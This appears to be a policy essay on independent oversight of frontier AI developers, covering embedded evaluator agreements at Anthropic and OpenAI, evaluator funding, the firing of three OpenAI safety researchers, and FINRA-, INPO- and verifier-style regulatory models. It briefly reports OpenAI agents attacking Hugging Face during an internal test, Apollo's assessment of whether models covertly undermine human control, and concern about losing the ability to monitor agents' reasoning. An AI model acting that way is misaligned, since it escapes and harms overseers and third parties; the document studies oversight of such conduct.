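The fear about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator who visits several developers could accidentally reveal one developer's methods to another. But a ban on working at two developers would stop the evaluator from comparing them. Apollo Research has argued instead for a specialist group that examines training runs at several companies. It acknowledges that developers understand their own runs better than outsiders can, but thinks this work could give the group rare expertise.

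Evaluators can also restrain themselves when no contract requires it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI on their Hugging Face investigation. The work grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

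But METR and Redwood also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Their motive was public-spirited, but the effect could still be the same as that of a commercial motive, because an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to avoid upsetting the developers who invite it.

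### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

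UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could matter more than the formal access, because outsiders can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is building a three-tier system, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval. Anthropic decides each evaluator's tier and said it would consider promoting SecureBio after the current review, so SecureBio has something to gain from pleasing the company.

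Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, in September, was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reports that critics doubted whether a consulting firm was qualified. Faculty also has a conflict of interest, because Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large companies use Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. On a plain reading, that partnership counts as the "other significant commercial business" that the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out.

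Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or tell them to leave. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a different objection to the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend much of their time keeping up with the reading. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, and said it should be judged by whether Anthropic added more evaluators as its models became more capable.

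### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, during these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. Two of the three say OpenAI told them they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke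 too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing.

OpenAI said all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

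The two sides seem to agree that contact with an outside organisation played a part. They disagree about whether anyone passed on something confidential, and whether OpenAI used this as a pretext. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, which is normal in a personnel case, and Korbak and Balesni describe conversations for which they received no written record. Mowshowitz found that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but few of those commentators could have known what happened.

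Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators. The three warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and still intended to bring in evaluators.

The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention the employees who talk to them. A written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator would let careful employees know what was safe to share, and would let a company with good reason to dismiss someone point to the rule they had broken. Ideally, someone outside the employee's chain of command would decide whether a breach had occurred, because the managers in that chain may be the people under examination.

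### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. The table lists their main terms. METR's task concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

| Evaluator | Task | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI picks the employees it can interview and can withhold some information | Two reports, after redactions |
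| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably assess its monitoring later | One selected run, with agreed access, resources and safety arrangements | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance | Findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", which the company doesn't define | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

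Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims in two stages. One claim is that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine human control while the company's own staff were using them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the announcements and lists what Apollo will receive at first, including unreleased models, relevant training data, records of suspicious behaviour and computing power for its own tests.

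OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold or redact it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This is a good rule but would be hard to enforce, because the pages that embarrass a company may also contain trade secrets. OpenAI can also redact the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

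Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had ignored a warning, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a document that proved it. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over employees' statements, which are most likely to matter when there is no document. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits its conclusions.

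Boise State Public Radio reported that if someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That might well deter an employee with bad news about a manager. Apollo can suggest people for OpenAI to approve, and OpenAI has a process for giving statements about things the evaluators learn informally. After the October dismissals, an approved list might reassure some employees, since those on it would at least have permission to speak.

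METR has more control over its questions than Apollo does, but only within one training run, where it can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had suggested that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

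Transluce, a non-profit research group, will look for missing tests, which can hide problems from everyone who relies on the results. This work could be very useful, but Transluce will be examining material that OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine isn't neutral, though most of its criticisms rest on published terms.

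Goodfire sells tools for analysing the inside of AI models. Mowshowitz points out that its agreement with OpenAI looks most like ordinary contract work. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings, and ISO would probably class the work as a first-party assessment if OpenAI controls it. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic partly owns Goodfire, having joined its $50 million funding round in 2025. Goodfire may do excellent technical work, but its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic mean it isn't a neutral body.

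### How the agreements compare with the pledge

None of the four agreements gives evaluators the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, its staff messaging system. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

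OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company describes this as a first phase that supports its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement developers signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomed the agreements because he thought the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to sign.

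A narrow scope can have advantages. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A team of six with four months and four specific claims might reach firmer conclusions than one with unrestricted access and too little time. But evaluators could get this benefit if they were allowed to narrow their own scope, without OpenAI choosing whom they interview.

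METR's arrangement at Anthropic is much closer to the pledges. It probably meets most of the requirements of AAL-2, while Apollo's at OpenAI falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 because Apollo relies more on what the company selects. Neither is close to AAL-4. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo says that truly independent evaluation needs employee-level access, with enough data and records to find the truth even if the developer were trying to hide it.

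### Who pays the evaluators?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, a policy that would also rule out a fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. It relies on donations instead. In 2024, the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by the conference organiser TED, announced about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR says companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also let it use their models for free.

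That free use is worth a lot. If six evaluators each used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, $2,400 worth a day, for 240 working days, they would use about $3.5 million worth at list prices. At the rate of OpenAI's heaviest users, $23,000 a day, the total would be about $33 million, nearly twice METR's share of the 2024 grant. Even small-scale testing is expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluating each of several AI agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits.

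An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to please a client, but its donors can have interests too. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the biggest funders of AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If an evaluator took their money and examined OpenAI, it would be examining a competitor of a company its donors had backed. It could partly address this concern by publishing its donors' names, their shareholdings and how much of its budget each one provides. Donors can also stop giving, and even a generous one would struggle to keep up with the growth in developers' spending.

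Fees would grow with the industry, but they would also give each developer a lot of power over evaluators, because there are so few developers. An evaluator with five clients paying equal fees would lose 20% of its income if one left. Enron's share of Andersen's income was far smaller, and Andersen still failed to stand up to it. Fees therefore seem a poor way to fund judgments of whether a model is safe enough to release, unless someone other than the developer picks the evaluator. They are less worrying for work like Goodfire's, where the client wants to find faults so it can fix them.

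In a pooled fund, several developers pay into one account and trustees distribute the money, so a harsh report about one developer needn't cost the evaluator its income. But if the fund were voluntary, an angry developer could leave. With six equal contributors, that would cut everyone's funding by a sixth, and evaluators might learn to avoid harsh reports. Contributions would need to be compulsory, or at least committed for several years. The trustees would also have to be independent of the developers, or they could stop funding evaluators that developers disliked.

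A pooled fund with firm commitments looks like the best of the three for routine work, with donations paying to study questions that no developer wants asked. But secure funding doesn't guarantee access, because a developer could still cut off an evaluator that published an unwelcome report.

### Scoring Apollo's agreement

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is useful to score because its terms are fairly detailed and because it does well on some criteria and poorly on others.

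| Part of independence | Terms | Who has more control |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | OpenAI invited Apollo to do the work | OpenAI |
| Payment | OpenAI provides the tools and computing power | OpenAI, at least over these resources |
| Questions | Four agreed claims, which Apollo tests independently | Shared |
| Access | Apollo sees sensitive records, but OpenAI can withhold some and picks the interviewees | Mostly OpenAI |
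| Publication | Apollo writes its own conclusions and can describe what is missing, but OpenAI can redact evidence | Mostly Apollo |
| Ending the work | Four months, on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI, which can switch off access |
| Later jobs | Apollo removes staff with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation | Apollo, though a financial interest may not include hopes of a job |

The recusal rule in the last row comes from Apollo Research's general conflict-of-interest policy, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI's consent. METR's agreement with Anthropic would score about the same on selection and ending the work, but clearly better on access and publication.

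These rows should not be added up into a single score. Apollo's right to describe its limits is more valuable than it looks, because it lets readers learn how OpenAI used its powers in the other rows. If Apollo reports that it asked for 20 attestations and received 19, the restriction on interviews probably did little harm. If it received only eight, readers should put much less weight on any reassuring conclusion. An evaluator without that right might have published the same conclusion in both cases.

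## Could an industry-funded authority do the job?

Apollo can tell readers what OpenAI withheld, but it can't make the company hand anything over. A self-regulatory organisation, funded by an industry to write and enforce rules for its members, could in principle demand the same access from every developer. Most 2026 proposals for such a body in AI copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is private and funded by brokers, but most of its power comes from federal law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan an AI version without any such law to give it power.

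### How FINRA works

FINRA supervises about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 people who deal in shares, bonds and other securities. It operates under the Maloney Act of 1938, which lets a private association register with the SEC and police its own members. Membership was optional at first, but most dealers had a good reason to join because members could refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other. Since 1983, federal law has required almost every firm that trades with the public to belong.

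FINRA, which oversees US brokers, collects more than $1 billion a year in fees from its members. Public representatives must outnumber industry ones on its board, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, so the biggest brokers can't fill every industry seat.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC publishes most of them for comment and can reject them. It can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners check whether firms comply. They can demand records and question staff, and anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. Penalties range from fines to expulsion, and a firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

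FINRA also runs the main arbitration service for American brokers. A customer can usually force a firm to arbitrate, and firms must use the service for most business disputes with each other. The arbitrators are not FINRA employees, the awards are public, and FINRA can suspend a firm that doesn't pay.

FINRA gets most of its power from compulsory membership. Suppose a voluntary AI authority told a developer to delay a model. If the delay would cost the developer $500 million in sales, and leaving the authority would cost it $100 million in lost customers, it would do better to leave. A broker can't avoid FINRA's orders this way, because it would lose almost all its business by leaving.

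The SEC's supervision matters too, partly because American courts are wary of giving private bodies public powers. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it thought expulsion without that review would probably be unconstitutional. If Congress let a private AI authority keep models off the market, a government agency would probably have to review those decisions as well.

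### FINRA's failures

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), failed to notice a pricing pattern among its own members that could raise investors' costs. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents a share instead of 12.5 cents, which could cost an investor an extra $125 to buy and later sell 1,000 shares.

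Dealers had a lot of influence over the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 1996, the SEC censured it for failing to police them and made it commit $100 million over five years to better enforcement. Two academics had found a suspicious pattern in public prices, and the SEC had the power to force a reform. Nobody could find an AI authority's lapses that way if the evidence was in developers' private test records.

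Government supervision isn't a guarantee either. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. Some staff had doubted they had authority over the product he sold. The SEC's own examiners had suspected him since 1997, but the agency did little for years.

An AI authority could have a similar gap if it reviewed only models that were about to go on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which a review before release would not have prevented.

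### From a federal plan to a private one

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let anyone download their models.

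At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would decide which models were advanced enough to count, whatever country they came from, and exempt the rest. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew.

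The reviews would be a lot of work. If six developers each released a frontier model every two months, and each review took the full 30 days, the body would have about three reviews under way at any time.

Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the plan, and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models.

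The Trump administration was already considering a similar body, an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* said that Wall Street and AI companies would help set the standards. It was unclear which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

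Some of the pressure for a regulator came from the developers. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. The government had also been pressing developers to submit models a month before release, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Hassabis's 30-day period would therefore have made an existing practice more formal.

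The federal plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李佳 (Li Jia) attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

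### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Most of the details come from unnamed sources in The Information's later article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which other outlets summarised.

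The companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- setting guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
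- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The planners disagreed about whether the authority should also test models itself. Some thought CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

The planners had considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, for chief executive. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were reportedly on the shortlist for chair. Li adds that the planners had not formally approached everyone on their lists.

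Two of the possible scientific advisers have relevant expertise but would also have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might need the authority's approval as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both could still advise on test methods, but Barnes would have to stay out of decisions about auditors, and Christiano out of decisions about OpenAI.

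As of early December, the companies don't appear to have launched the authority, named its leaders or published its rules. They had not decided who could join and didn't expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair. He still campaigns for international standards.

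The table compares the three AI plans with FINRA.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Administration's draft | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal law, supervised by the SEC | Federal oversight | Would report to the SEC | None planned at launch |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Voluntary review at first, then a condition of US deployment | Unclear | Undecided |
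| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Unclear | Industry |
| Board | Public majority | Includes independent experts and open-source developers | Unclear | Not announced |
| Who approves the rules | SEC | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently the authority itself |
| Inspection | Can demand records and testimony | Tests models before release | Would vet models, by unspecified tests | Would support outside testers and might test too |
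| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Unclear | Not set out |
| Disputes | Compulsory arbitration | Not covered | Unclear | Not among the reported tasks |

The Standards Authority would have FINRA's funding without the features that make brokers obey. The SEC's supervision of investment banks shows the risk. From 2004, the agency supervised the five biggest Wall Street investment banks under a voluntary scheme. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had needed buyers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the scheme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". Compulsory regulation didn't prevent every failure either. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with a full-time federal regulator, collapsed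 the same week.

### The nuclear industry's alternative

The American nuclear industry has a private safety body that relies much less on formal penalties. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. One company's accident had hurt the whole industry, so in December 1979 nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

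Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks watching how each plant operates. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant scores a 4 has to face peers who know it. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

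Embarrassment and insurance weren't always enough. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two most senior executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's private pressure depends on members' fear of the regulator.

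American reactors became much more reliable after INPO's creation. They produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and owners could profit from running plants well. Both bodies missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining.

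AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's reasons to cooperate, because a disaster at one of them would probably bring public anger on the rest. But they lack most of what makes INPO work:

- **A regulator.** The NRC can shut a reactor. The US government did get Anthropic to disable two models, but it had to use export controls, which Congress didn't write for this purpose.
- **Insurance.** No mutual insurer covers the main AI developers and ties their premiums to a common safety grade.
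- **Full membership.** The Standards Authority has three planned founders, and other important developers might never join.
- **Little competition.** Most electricity companies had local monopolies in the 1980s, so a company lost nothing by showing a distant one how to run a plant safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff.

INPO's secrecy would also be a problem. Plant staff can speak more frankly when their mistakes won't appear in a newspaper, but the public isn't reassured by grades it can't see. The NRC fills this gap by inspecting the plants itself and publishing most of its findings. A confidential AI body could make developers more careful, but outsiders would still have only the developers' own assurances.

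### Money, expertise and speed

The best argument for industry funding is that testing frontier models takes expensive computing power and people whom developers can pay far more than a government can. A FINRA-style body could charge developers enough to compete for those people, and Hassabis gives this as his reason for wanting industry money.

Like a voluntary pooled fund for evaluators, an industry-funded authority could become dependent on a few companies. FINRA can withstand losing a member, but an AI authority with three equal contributors would lose a third of its income if one left.

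The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three specialists including former AI advisers at the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, suggests splitting the work so that no money from AI companies goes towards defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons, and the evaluations would be separate from both the definitions and the equipment. This removes the most worrying use of industry money while keeping the use that is hardest to replace. But someone would still have to pay for the neutral part, and if a legislature did, it could cut the funding the following year.

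The three specialists compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid for their ratings before 2008. They also doubt that a public majority on the board is enough, because public members' interests can change. A retired executive with shares in a developer could sit in a public seat.

An industry-funded AI authority would face a security problem that FINRA has never had. It would have access to every leading developer's unreleased models and might discover how to use one in a cyberattack, so foreign spies would have a strong reason to break into it. This risk justifies strict security and letting government specialists handle the most sensitive tests, although secrecy would also make it harder for the public to find the authority's mistakes.

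Supporters also say a private body could keep up with AI better than a government agency. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter. Copying FINRA exactly would make this difficult, because the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed rule. A test could be two versions out of date by the time the overseeing agency approved it. The agency could instead approve the general requirements, such as testing whether a model helps users make biological weapons, and let the authority update the questions without seeking approval each time.

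### Who is left out

The reported opposition from Meta and Nvidia matters even if it is self-interested. Meta might have to submit its models for review, and Nvidia sells chips that developers would need less urgently in a slowdown. But if two of the industry's most powerful companies can help to stop a federal body, the three founders can't claim to represent the whole industry. A voluntary authority would also have no power over Meta if Meta chose not to join.

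Li reports that some people in the industry worry the authority could become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-source developers, who might have little say in its standards. This concern resembles Aidan Gomez's charge of a cartel. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect most start-ups, but not a small developer whose model was good enough to count as frontier.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, objecting to the fixed costs of AI regulation. Large developers can spread the cost of compliance over one family of models, he wrote, but businesses that make many small custom models can't. He was criticising Amodei's proposals for legislation, not the Standards Authority. An authority could charge fees in proportion to revenue and reserve board seats for small and open-source developers,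 much as FINRA reserves seats for small brokers. These measures wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the tests themselves favour the founders.

Other critics doubt that the industry should police itself at all. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. He was writing about Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, but his point applies at least as well to the Standards Authority. According to Li, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

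### Could it certify?

The authority plans to accredit auditors by setting qualifications for them, and it could probably do this fairly well. It can check that an evaluator is competent and has disclosed its conflicts of interest without judging a founder's model. It could also assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors. This might be the most useful thing it could do, since it would prevent developers from choosing lenient evaluators. But an authority that approves auditors can also remove one for a harsh report, so auditors would need a right of appeal to someone the authority's members don't control.

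Certifying the models would be harder. Thirty days is short compared with the four months Apollo has to examine four claims at OpenAI. The authority would also need tests that developers hadn't seen, or developers could train their models to pass them. Hassabis expects the authority to write such tests eventually but to consult developers on the early ones.

Outsiders could get some evidence of the authority's strictness from how often it rejected its founders' models. In the earlier example, about a quarter of the models that developers approve are unsafe, so a checker that caught every unsafe one would have only about a 0.3% chance of passing 20 in a row. Twenty straight passes would therefore suggest that either real models are much safer than in the example or the authority is too lenient. Under the current plan, a developer could ignore a failing grade, since nobody has said what the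 penalty would be.

### Could it arbitrate?

The Standards Authority looks least suited to settling disputes between developers, which isn't among its reported tasks. When one broker accuses another, FINRA can choose arbitrators with no stake in either firm from thousands of people who know the business. In frontier AI, most of the experts work for the accuser, the accused or another competitor. If Anthropic accused OpenAI of weakening its safeguards, Google would be the only founder not directly involved, and it competes with both.

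Members could still agree by contract to use outside arbitrators, give them access to models and records, and publish the results. This would be better than having no forum for safety disputes. But the agreement would bind only members, so it would not cover a dispute with Meta, SpaceXAI or a Chinese developer.

The authority's work on voluntary commitments could help more modestly, for example by defining what counts as "comparable" safeguards in OpenAI's clause about competitors. A shared definition would leave the two sides less to argue about, though it wouldn't settle who was right.

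### Could it set standards?

Writing standards is the job that best fits an industry-funded body, because the companies know the most about how tests go wrong. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) conclude from 50 interviews with standards experts that the traditional international bodies have good reputations and processes but struggle with fast-moving technology and questions of values. They suggest leaving well-established issues to those bodies and developing partner organisations for the newest technical ones. The Standards Authority could be such a partner.

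An industry-funded authority could most safely be trusted with technical methods, such as how much computing power to allow in a test, how to check for leaked answers and what an incident report should contain. A public body should decide how much danger is acceptable, because the companies have a stake in the answer and the people who would bear the risk aren't members of the authority. The authority could advise on how to measure that danger.

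Some of the planned founders seem to want more than a voluntary body. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for legislation covering risk assessments, audits and the pace of development. He wants the government to be able to halt dangerous models. Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety laws more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

FINRA's earliest predecessor also began without legal powers. Investment bankers founded it as a voluntary conference in 1936, after the Supreme Court struck down the law behind their earlier code of conduct. The conference couldn't discipline dealers who didn't join. It worked with the SEC on what became the Maloney Act of 1938.

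## Could licensed private verifiers or insurers do the job?

An industry authority would have no competitors, so it wouldn't lose work if its tests fell out of date. Several legislatures have considered a market instead, in which the government would license private checkers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each developer would hire one. Some critics would rather make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that covers a dangerous company may have to pay for the damage.

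The licensing system works roughly like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that a model must not give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. It leaves the choice of tests to the verifiers.
2. Private bodies apply for licences. Each explains which tests it would use, who its experts are and how it stays independent of the AI industry.
3. A developer picks a licensed verifier, which examines the developer's models and safety practices and reports on whether they achieve the outcome.
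4. A developer that passes may get a legal benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits.
5. The government can withdraw the licence of a verifier that does poor work.

Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that developers understand frontier models better than officials do, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up with the technology. A verifier could change its tests as soon as the science changed, and might lose clients if it fell behind. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out this reasoning but objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers.

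### Hadfield, Ball and Fathom

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In Hadfield's version, developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of their choice.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, proposed a voluntary certification that would reward developers with protection from lawsuits by victims of a customer's misuse. If a criminal used a certified developer's chatbot to write ransomware, for example, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless or deceitful, and the protection would never cover a model that escaped during the developer's own testing.

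If the government revoked a verifier's licence under Ball's plan, all its clients would lose their protection too. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier that looked likely to lose its licence, but also a reason to lobby against any revocation. A government might also hesitate to expose several large companies to lawsuits at once.

Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, turned Ball's idea into model legislation. In its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the state sets the outcomes after hearing from the public, and companies that pass earn a "gold standard" seal. Legal protection is optional. Fathom has since moved closer to Hadfield on catastrophic risks, arguing in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verification should be compulsory for these risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

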